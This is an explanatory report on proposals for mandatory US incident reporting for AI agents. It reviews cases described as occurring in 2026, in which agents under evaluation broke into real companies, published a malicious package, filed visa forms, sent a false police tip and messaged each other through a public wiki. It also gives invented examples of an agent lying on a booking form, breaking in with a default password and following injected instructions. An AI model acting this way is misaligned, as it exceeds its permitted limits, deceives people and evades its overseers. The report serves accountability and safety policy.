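# Mandatory federal incident reporting for AI agents

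## What incident reporting is and why AI agents need their own rules

Incident reporting is the practice of recording events that caused harm, or nearly did, and sending the record to a body that can learn from it. The Federal Aviation Administration tracks aviation incidents this way, and the Food and Drug Administration tracks medical device failures. The term usually means reports to an independent outside organisation, not entries in a company's own bug list. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, concentrates on these outside reports. Researchers had for years proposed a legal duty to tell one national office when an AI agent fails, acts against its instructions or takes part in a security breach. Policymakers in Washington took the proposal more seriously during 2026,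 when agents under test at several leading companies broke into outside computer systems.

### From chatbot to agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as browsing the web, running code or making payments, to reach a goal that someone gave it. If a woman wants to move her dental appointment to next week, a chatbot would write a message to the clinic for her to send or ignore, while an agent would move the appointment for her.

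It does so in a loop. The language model at the agent's core produces a request to read her calendar, ordinary software carries out the request (this is a "tool call"), and the result goes back to the model as text. The calendar shows that Thursday afternoon is free. The next calls open the clinic's website, log in with her saved password, and fetch the list of free times. Another call then submits the booking form for Thursday at three, and a last one writes the new time into her calendar. Unless the product is built to pause for her approval, she sees none of this until it is over.

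*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to make at least three tool calls on its own from a general request and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them. In two of the five browser agents in the index, users had no easy way to step in once a task had started. According to the index, an agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on what it wrote.

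A report about an agent therefore has more to describe. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what such a report needs. With a conventional AI system, they argue, the whole event may consist of one input and one output. An agent incident involves a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory reads and changes to other systems. Agents also combine tools and data sources as they run, so the conditions behind a failure may never have existed during testing. The researchers concede that none of these features is strictly unique to agents, only much more pronounced in them. That is fair, but the older forms are still inadequate for agents. If the dental errand goes wrong, a report that gives only the request and the final result will not show which of six calls caused the problem.

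### Failure, misalignment and breach

The same errand can go wrong in several ways, and they call for different remedies. The cases that follow are invented.

The clinic's site lists a free slot on "04/03", meaning 3 April. The agent reads this as 4 March and books the wrong day. This is an ordinary failure because the agent had the right aim and used permitted means but did the job badly, and better handling of dates would prevent it.

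Now suppose that next week is full, but the form reserves some times for patients in severe pain. The agent falsely ticks the pain box and gets the appointment. Nobody told it to lie, and its user might be appalled to find out. This is called misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developer or operator did not intend. It is harder to notice than the wrong date because the agent completed the task.

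A security breach is unauthorised access to, or damage to, a computer system or its information. For example, an attacker hides text in a patient review on the clinic's page, telling any visiting agent to send its user's calendar to an outside address. The woman's agent follows the instruction, so the attacker has used her own agent to steal her calendar. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection.

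In another version, two of these happen at once. The agent finds no open appointments, comes across the staff login page, tries a default password, gets in and creates a slot. The clinic has suffered a security breach caused by a misaligned agent running an errand for a patient.

Neither established kind of report covers that last event. Computer security reporting, as Pustozerova and colleagues describe it, assumes a malicious attacker and treats the operator of the attacked system as the victim. AI incident reporting has mostly started from the harm that a faulty output did to somebody. In the clinic's case, there was a break-in but no malicious person, and the output looked like success. Federal guidance published in October 2026 addresses this problem by classifying incidents according to whether the AI system was the source or a computer system was the target. Hoefer (2026) points out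 in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that both can be true.

Many publicly recorded incidents involve no attacker. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records from 2022 to 2026 and coded each for who or what acted. The AI system itself acted in 380 of them and was the target in 69. Ninety-two were safety failures that no adversary had triggered, and in 87 of those somebody suffered a real consequence. The figures cover only incidents that became public, and Kumar and colleagues warn against reading them as failure rates.

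The line between ordinary failure and misalignment is the hardest to draw from outside. According to one of the registry's records, in July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The agent may have botched a command, or it may have overridden an instruction that blocked its goal. The result is the same in both cases, so only the instructions and the sequence of steps can show which happened, and sometimes even they may not be enough. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a much smaller case with the same ambiguity, in which a user asked an agent to check the price of eggs and it bought them.

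### The reporting chain

In an incident reporting system, a person or company that detects an event reports it to an office, which pools the report with others. Analysts look for causes and patterns, the office warns others at risk, and someone corrects the fault.

In the clinic break-in, the clinic may never notice an extra appointment, and the agent's developer will notice only if a person or an automated system reviews the logs. If no one detects the incident, none of the later steps can happen, and no law can make a company report what it has not seen. In one real case, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company detected it only in late September, according to Hoefer.

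If the developer finds the break-in, blocks that behaviour and tells nobody, its own product is safer, but the clinic still has a factory-set password and other developers learn nothing. Late or misdirected reports cause some of the same harm. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

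Pooling reports can reveal hazards that a single report would not. One agent guessing one password could be a fluke, but thirty such reports from unconnected businesses would point to a hazard. Near misses, events that did no harm but easily could have, are worth pooling too. In Hoefer's account, an accident shows what failed once, while a collection of close calls can show what nearly fails again and again, and which safeguards catch it.

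Without analysis, the pooled reports only record what happened. In the clinic's case, the cause may lie in the model's training, or in a product that didn't limit which pages the agent could try, and the obvious remedy of a new password would fix neither. According to Dixon and Frase, investigators of American transport accidents establish root causes, and safety measures follow from their findings.

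The last steps of incident reporting are sharing the lessons and checking the repairs, and failures there are the easiest to miss. GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance, notes in its September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the European Union's rules do not require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident with the rest of the industry, so a finding can stop at the company that made it. GovAI also wants someone to check that companies make the repairs they promise, because otherwise the same failure may recur and be reported again.

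A legal duty to report directly affects one link of this chain. It does little good if companies cannot detect the events or if the office that receives the reports has no analysts. Much of the difficulty in designing a federal system comes from the other links.

### Who reports, and to whom

Dixon and Frase sort reporting into three types, and later writing on AI incidents often uses the same terms. In mandatory reporting, regulations require organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency, and those that don't may face legal consequences. Voluntary reporting permits and encourages reports from people and groups, often under clear guidelines. Citizen reporting comes from the public, journalists and watchdog organisations.

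Citizen, voluntary and mandatory reporting each have gaps. When Dixon and Frase wrote in March 2024, only two databases tried to capture AI incidents in general, and both relied on media stories submitted by the public. The two classified harm differently, so researchers could not easily combine them. Citizen reporting is further limited for agents because journalists cannot see what an agent does inside a company's test environment. Voluntary reporting in American health care left incidents out and produced data that nobody could compare. Mandatory reporting covers only the events that the rule defines and the organisations it binds.

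They proposed a hybrid system in which companies would have to report a defined set of incidents and could voluntarily report others, while the public could report incidents that both channels missed. They cite evidence from other sectors that mandatory reporting is associated with higher reporting rates and fewer adverse events, but places that adopt strict reporting may well have been more careful already.

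In a central reporting system, one office receives all reports. In Dixon and Frase's federated framework, a single authority, such as the federal government, sets minimum requirements, and many agencies and private organisations adapt and apply them. This differs from the everyday sense of "federated", in which many bodies would collect reports under their own rules. Under the framework, reports about a bank's agent could go to a financial regulator and reports about a hospital's agent to a health regulator, on forms with the same core questions.

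They oppose having no common core at all. In health care, for example, states adopted a standard list of serious medical events, each in its own way, and the differences made it hard to put together a national picture of what was going wrong. A central office is the simplest way to avoid that problem, but it is further removed from the sectors where agents work.

### The case for a federal duty

A company that runs an AI agent knows about its own incidents but very few of those at other companies. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that has called for a national incident database, told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that no central database collected incidents. She said companies could trace root causes if they saw several incidents at once.

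Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined depended on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. They call this shared dependence a potential source of "single points of failure". A fault in a model update could cause incidents at a bank and a travel agency in the same week. Each would see only its own incident and have no reason to suspect that the other had one too.

Companies largely choose what to disclose. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of the 30 agents and found none for 135 of the 240 entries. The public's sources of information about incidents are useful but not dependable. GovAI notes that the public has learnt of recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, companies that agents had breached and the AI firms' own announcements.

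Better testing before release would reduce incidents, but it cannot replace reports of what happens in use. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious outcome. A federal office could also ask how much companies use their agents, which cannot be worked out from news stories. Sean McGregor, who launched one of the two citizen databases, told Bloomberg Government that people trust aviation because the government knows how safe flying is per mile; there is no comparable measure yet for agents.

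The objections are mostly about scope and timing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told the same outlet that sweeping requirements would burden companies and yield little useful information, and he preferred a narrower focus on critical incidents. He has a point, since too many trivial reports would hinder the analysis that the system exists to support. But this is more a reason to define incidents carefully than to reject any reporting duty. At a House hearing on 2 December 2026, which Johnson (2026) covered in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, Representative Eric Burlison asked how effective a rule could be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then. Congress could partly address that concern by setting the duty in law and letting an agency update the details.

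Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another witness, attributed the recent break-ins to human decisions, because people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and started the runs. He wanted the government to enforce existing law. Chilson may well be right about the causes, but officials need to know that an incident happened before they can enforce the law, and a reporting duty would give them that information.

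Lawsuits are the harder problem. Hoefer observes that a candid report on what failed and when engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. Jeanmarie replies that participating in a reporting system documents a company's due diligence. That will help a company that reported early and fixed the fault, but not one whose report shows that it knew about the fault and waited.

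As of early December 2026, no federal law clearly requires companies to report when agents break out of their limits, as Fischer and Presta note. A California rule already binds the largest developers, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force called disclosure mandatory but named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The guidance that three federal agencies issued the same month is voluntary. Members of Congress are preparing bills with reporting requirements, according to Johnson, and the White House task force is still designing a process for companies to report.

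## The agent incidents of 2026 and how they came to light

Federal law did not clearly require anyone to report the agent incidents of 2026, so they became public haphazardly. Some came out because a victim or a journalist revealed them first, others because a company searched its records and chose to publish what it found.

Most of the incidents began during evaluations, the set tasks a developer uses to measure what a model can do before releasing it. In a cybersecurity evaluation, the model is supposed to break into a mock-up inside a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the systems around it. Developers usually switch off some safeguards for these tests to see the model's full ability. A gap in the sandbox therefore exposes real companies to an agent that has been told to attack and has fewer safeguards to stop it.

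### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI says in its technical report, published on 26 August, that agents running on these models reached the public internet on 8 July. The agents inferred that Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, might hold material that would help them solve their tasks, and they broke in. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused accounts belonging to customers of two other companies.

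METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. It found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had been exchanging messages, and that 700 of them later took part in the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

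On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd behaviour by agents on its internal systems. This behaviour was separate from the break-in at Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learnt that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Until then, neither company had linked the break-in to OpenAI's models. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible, and announced this publicly on 21 July.

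OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June the monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later.

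Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that its incident response leaders had not understood what the messages between agents meant. The company had the information in May, but it did not reach the people who could have used it.

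### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic started searching the records of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In all three, a Claude model was doing a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that ran the test environment, had left the model with internet access, although its instructions said it had none.

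The most damaging incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it worked out that the system was real and continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry programmers use to install Python code. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's database. In the third incident, an unreleased research model could not reach its assigned target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

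The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three companies on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's automatic checks had removed the malicious package, but no one traced it to Anthropic as a result.

A fourth incident became public on 9 September. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic had used an AI agent to carry out its July search, which missed the set of runs in which this happened, although they also had internet access. Staff found the runs in August while gathering records for an independent review by METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, of which an AI model reviewed 9.2 million more closely. The company reported no other case of similar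 severity.

In the same post, Anthropic withdrew part of its July explanation. It had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything they encountered was simulated. It now judged that the models had leaned towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had acted recklessly. The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence in isolation, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time. The post also disclosed that the model in the Opus 4.7 case had deleted some of the victim's records, a fact the July account had omitted.

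The July account was right about the victims and the broad outline but partly wrong about the cause, and correcting it took six weeks of experiments. Anthropic says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. Trading thoroughness for speed seems reasonable, provided that somebody expects the second account and reads it.

### Meta, Google and a shared testing firm

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its Muse Spark models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. The news site The Information first reported the incident, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a dated list of such cases on a weblog. Meta blamed a misconfiguration at Irregular that had given the model internet access. Risky Bulletin, a security newsletter, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and notes that few details, such as the victim's name, were available.

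The dates are clearer in Google's case. In May its Gemini model got into the protected systems of three companies during another Irregular test, and each time it ended the intrusion after determining that the company was real. Google knew about this in July. Willison records that Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google applied its own threshold for public disclosure, saying the hacks did not warrant it because the model had done no harm and had stopped at once. That may describe the damage fairly, but unauthorised access to three companies' systems is a security breach even if it ends quickly.

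OpenAI also had a case at Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face one, in which a model attacked a real website that shared a name with the fictional target. By early August, The Record, a cybersecurity news site, had linked Irregular to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Irregular argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the later disclosures all refer to one underlying issue. Its engineers had invented a company name without realising that it matched a real domain, and models from several customers targeted that domain.

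If that is right, different developers' models broke into the same organisation, and no developer could have known this from its own records. But a shared scenario would explain only one of Anthropic's first three incidents, because Anthropic says each came from a different scenario. The total number of incidents also depends on whether those from the shared scenario are counted separately for each developer or as one incident with a single cause.

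### Visa forms and a false police tip

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a different kind of incident, in which agents used public websites under false pretences. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that agents under evaluation submitted 20 applications for nonimmigrant visas through the State Department's live website, one in May and 19 in August. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that they did so after the practice environments they were supposed to use failed to load. All 20 forms were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic's post did not name the websites, but The New York Times identified the State Department from two sources, in a passage that Willison quotes.

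In the other case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip on 18 July, posing as somebody with information about an unsolved homicide. *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (Viviani, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and the police confirmed the incident. Anthropic discovered it more than two months later, in late September by Hoefer's account. The tip does not seem to have diverted police resources, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), which adds that neither the model's name nor the content of the tip was public.

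EconoTimes reports that an internal review of transcripts uncovered these cases and that Anthropic notified US officials in early October. The review also found attempts to use property-map tools and other government services without authorisation or payment.

No agent in these cases stole data, and the direct harm was slight, but the cases still matter for judging the earlier incidents. Anthropic had argued in September that in ordinary use, when nobody is instructing them to carry out an attack, its models were unlikely to behave as they had in the cyber tests. Filling in a government form is much closer to ordinary use than a hacking exercise is. The August filings also came after the company began its July review. It is unclear whether the search of 481 million records missed the visa forms and the tip, did not cover them, or ranked them as less serious.

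### Agents on Epoch AI's website

The latest case involved a company called Trajectory Labs. In *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes three events in October 2026. It reports that agents probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated staff but got no private data. The agents were taking part in a third-party alignment evaluation, a test by an outside organisation of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

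By then the press had been writing for three months about tests that spilled onto the internet, but despite that warning, some testing setups had evidently not changed. A reporting duty that applied only to the large developers might also miss an incident like this, depending on whether the testing company had to tell those developers about it.

### How long each step took

The table counts delays from the first day of each event. Where only the month is known, the delay is a range from the shortest to the longest possible. "Late September" means 21 to 30 September, and a dash means there is no firm date.

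| Case | Event (2026) | Developer found it | Victim told | Government told | Public | Days from event to discovery | Days from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July (link to victim: 20 July) | 20 July | — | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | 8 | 5 (Hugging Face); 10 (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic, first three break-ins | April (earliest) | 24 July | 27 July | — | 30 July | 85–114 | 91–120 |
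| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | — | 9 September | 182–242 | 221–251 |
| Meta, one company | — | — | — | — | 5 August | — | — |
| Google, three companies | May | July | — | — | 18 September | 31–91 | 110–140 |
| Anthropic, visa applications | May (1); August (19) | By early October | Early October | Early October (the victim) | 9 October | — | 131–161 (first form); 39–69 (August forms) |
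| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | Late September | By 9 October | Early October | 9 October | 65–74 | 83 |
| Trajectory Labs agents at Epoch AI | October | — | — | — | — | — | — |

Most of the delay came before the developers discovered the incidents. Anthropic discovered the earliest of its first three break-ins at least 85 days after it happened, notified the victims three days later, and told the public three days after that. OpenAI informed Hugging Face within a day of its own alert. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would have done little to shorten these delays.

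Google was the exception because it kept its cases private for between 49 and 79 days after learning of them, until a newspaper reported them. A reporting deadline would have made a difference in Google's case if the law had counted the intrusions as reportable.

Late discovery leaves victims exposed for longer. The company that a Claude model broke into in April did not know for 88 to 117 days that an outsider had been inside its systems. If the model took passwords, those passwords may have kept working all that time. Anyone else who found the same weakness could also have used it.

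The column for notice to government is nearly empty. In its July post, Anthropic mentions telling the testing firm and the victims but no public authority. The notices with a known date concern the October disclosures, in which the victims were government bodies. OpenAI's late message to the Australian government about the Medicare portal was also a notice to a victim. These officials heard about incidents because their own agencies were affected, which is a poor way for government to learn about incidents at private companies.

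### Who found them

The table covers ten cases, counting each of Anthropic's four break-ins separately. In six of the ten, the developer found the incident itself. All six were Anthropic's, and the company found them only when it went back through old records. A victim was first to detect one case, the intrusion at Hugging Face.

It is less clear how the other three cases were discovered. Google learnt in July about events in May, and Irregular says it reviewed all its relevant logs after one customer raised the problem, so the Google and Meta cases probably also came from later searches by the developer or the testing firm. Epoch AI published its own case but may not have been the first to notice it. No developer in the ten cases is known to have caught the agent in the act and stopped it before it reached an outside system.

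One encouraging aspect of these events is that a report from one company can help others know what to look for. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI recognise its own agents' work, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and the disclosures about Irregular's other customers followed Anthropic's findings.

Outsiders played a larger part in exposing other incidents from 2026. OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board, and a volunteer moderator noticed in June and began deleting the messages, according to SiliconANGLE. The agents responded by creating backup pages. OpenAI did not disclose the episode for weeks, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, and independent researchers made it public. Some of the same researchers then revealed that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.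 After the wiki reports, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its own sites and found unauthorised edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and hundreds of thousands of data queries.

### What disclosed cases leave out

Wikimedia's experience suggests that the number of known incidents depends on who has looked, which is the main weakness in this evidence. Anthropic accounts for six of the ten cases, but it also searched hundreds of millions of records and published the results. A developer that never searched would have nothing to disclose and would appear to have the best record, so the cases don't show which company's agents are safest.

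They don't show how often incidents happen either. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's July search found six offending runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much higher rate when it deliberately gave agents internet access with some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Its technical paper, as quoted by Willison, reports 19 instances in 122 attempts, or roughly one in six, which is more than 3,000 times Anthropic's rate. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and ways of counting differed, but test conditions clearly affect the rate a great deal.

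OpenAI says that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, and Anthropic says that its released models' safeguards would have blocked the break-ins it disclosed in July. If so, customers' agents should cause fewer incidents of this sort per task. But they perform many more tasks, often with their users' real accounts and passwords. Thousands of businesses may hold the records of those tasks and have no plans to search them.

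Most of the cases also involved conduct that looks alarming in the log, such as an attack on a company or a lie to the police. Less obvious misconduct, such as the dental agent falsely ticking the pain box, may never come to light.

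## Deciding which events must be reported

Google kept its model's break-ins at three companies private because they fell below its own threshold for disclosure. A reporting law would replace such company thresholds with one definition for everybody. Too narrow a definition would miss break-ins like those of 2026, while an overly broad one would make analysts spend their time on minor errors, such as wrongly booked dental appointments.

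The nearest thing to an official American definition appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It sets out ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. All ten are voluntary, including the one on notifying the government. According to gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), the practices may also apply to deployers, but they focus on unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. A law would have to apply more broadly, because customers' agents do far more work than agents under test.

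### Control incidents

The agencies' central term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI. In a control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits their operator set, either to define the task or to keep it under human oversight. The limits can be implicit. If the dental agent tries a default password on the clinic's staff page, that counts even though its user never mentioned passwords, because a request for an appointment doesn't imply permission to break in.

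The definition does not require harm, or even an effect on anyone outside the company. The federal approach seems to have changed during 2026. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed a category for misuse and malfunction that covered only events in which an AI system caused harm. The July break-ins, some of which did little visible damage, became public between the workshop and the guidance.

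Under the federal definition, it also doesn't matter whether the Replit agent that deleted a database during a freeze on changes made a mistake or disobeyed, which is the hardest question about that incident. The deletion broke an explicit limit either way, so a company could report such an event at once and work out later whether it was an ordinary failure or misalignment.

The word "significant" would cause trouble in a law. The agent that bought eggs when its user had asked only for the price made an unauthorised purchase. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions as examples of control incidents, so this one is excluded only because the amount was small. The agencies advise each company to set its own severity criteria and leave common severity scores to future work. That is reasonable in voluntary guidance, but in a law it would let each company decide which of its incidents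 were significant.

The other term is "operator". At Replit, a customer ordered the freeze, and a customer may or may not be the operator. A law should count limits set by the developer, the deployer or the user.

### When is an action "uninstructed"?

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. Suppose the woman with the dental appointment tells her agent to find her a slot "whatever it takes", and it breaks into the booking system. She would say she never asked for that, but a company defending its agent might disagree. If broad instructions excuse whatever they could conceivably cover, companies could report fewer incidents by ignoring the agencies' advice to state the scope and limits of each task clearly. It would be better to treat an action as instructed only if the person giving the order specifically asked for it or plainly expected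 it.

The tests at Irregular raise a more awkward problem. The models that attacked a real company had instructions to attack a fictional one of the same name. On a literal reading of the definition, the operator had directed the attack, so there was no control incident. The agencies are very unlikely to have meant this, since their examples include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error, and an operator who thinks a target is fictional has implicitly ruled out real ones. But a company's lawyers could still argue for the literal reading, and it would be odd to pass a law that left the status of the year's best-known incidents in dispute.

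A group of agents can do something its operator would not have allowed, even if each agent stays within its own limit. For example, forty purchasing agents at one company might each have a limit of $500 per order. If all forty notice the same shortage and place a $500 order for the same part, the company spends $20,000 when one order would have been enough. Regulators would therefore have to compare what the group did with what the operator would have allowed the group to do.

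Agents also give each other orders. An order from another agent comes from neither the operator nor, usually, an adversary, so the resulting action looks uninstructed. But an operator may have set up one agent to direct the rest, and could then claim to have authorised everything the lead agent ordered. The simplest rule is to trace each order back to its source and treat the action as uninstructed if no person asked for it, however many agents passed the order along. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face had been exchanging messages, which shows why a rule is needed.

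### Hijacked agents

The agencies exclude prompt injection. They consider an agent's action instructed if it follows an attacker's hidden text or results from a backdoor planted in the model. They reason that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. A hijacked agent is mainly a target, so its case falls under ordinary cybersecurity practice. Raunak and Cihon had made a similar distinction in May, classifying prompt injection as an attack against AI.

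It makes sense to distinguish agents that break their limits unprompted from hijacked ones when deciding what to do about an incident. A developer can retrain or confine the first kind, while the second needs better defences against hostile text. Reports of the two kinds of incident also differ. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, explains that security teams need to know how easily an attacker could repeat an exploit and how widely attackers already know about it, because publicising a little-known weakness may help attackers more than defenders.

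The exclusion works badly as a test of whether to report at all. A company's log may show at once that an agent sent a customer's files to a stranger, but finding the hidden text that caused it could take weeks. Misleading text also isn't always hostile. If the clinic's website has a note for its own staff, "cancel all Friday bookings", and a visiting agent takes this as an order, no adversary was involved and the cancellation counts as uninstructed. So the same behaviour falls inside or outside the definition depending on what a web page's author intended, which the reporting company can only guess.

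A hijacked agent may also do more than its hijacker asked. Suppose the woman's agent sends her calendar to an attacker as ordered, then, without being told to, uses the clinic's default password to fetch other patients' records. On a literal reading, fetching the records is a control incident even though the attack triggered it, and the guidance does not explain how to separate the two actions.

The federal term "control incident" also leaves out misuse. When a criminal directs an agent to break into a bank, the agent is following its operator's instructions, so the term does not apply. A reporting duty that relied on this term alone would miss agents acting on criminal orders. Raunak and Cihon's May category did include malicious use, and NIST is still considering the subject. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about its report on the May event, lists misuse among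 the harms that the report examines.

This suggests using the same report form whatever the cause, with a question about whether the company suspects an attacker. Analysts can pass the report to security specialists if the answer changes. The OECD post similarly recommends clear routes from "AI safety incident" to "AI security incident", because it is often unclear whether an event reveals a weakness that attackers could use.

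### Near misses

In the federal guidance, a near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses the more common meaning, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If an agent enters a company's database and leaves without touching anything, the event is a near miss under the common definition but a full incident under the federal one. Statistics would be unreliable if a law and its reporting form used different definitions.

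The federal version suits agents better because it treats the break-in itself as the failure. Its weakness is the word "foreseeable", since a test environment left connected to the internet creates a foreseeable risk every time an agent runs in it. If every such run counted as a near miss, most reports would describe runs in which nothing happened. Companies should report the faulty connection once, and add individual runs only where an agent tried to cross a limit and something stopped it.

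### The industry's draft

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations, published a draft scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance wants members to report incidents through a neutral body so that other members can benefit. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the scheme as confidential, focused on learning and open to comments from anyone.

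According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report an incident when an AI system gets into or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or continues to probe a live target after its operator suspects that the probing is unauthorised. They would also have to report certain near misses.

The SAFE draft, as quoted by Axios, states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." Believing that an environment was simulated may explain an incident but does not remove the duty to report it. This is clearer than the federal wording in the cases where clarity matters most. Under SAFE, nobody needs to settle whether the models in Irregular's tests were following orders, or what they believed, before sending a report.

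SAFE is narrower in other ways. It does not appear to cover the Replit deletion, because the agent had permission to access the database and leaked nothing. The third situation also depends on the operator's suspicion, and an operator who never checks the logs won't suspect anything.

Under its timetable, members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and Cybersecurity Dive reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. SAFE would get a confidential first report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days.

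The alliance had more than 120 members when it published the draft. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped to write it, and NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* names Amazon and Visa as new members. OpenAI and Anthropic were not members. Google was also absent when the alliance launched in July, according to *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026). Those three companies' models account for nearly all the break-ins disclosed in 2026. Without the companies, SAFE would receive reports of such events mainly from victims, and several victims had not noticed the break-ins. Government agencies could attend only as "non-controlling observers".

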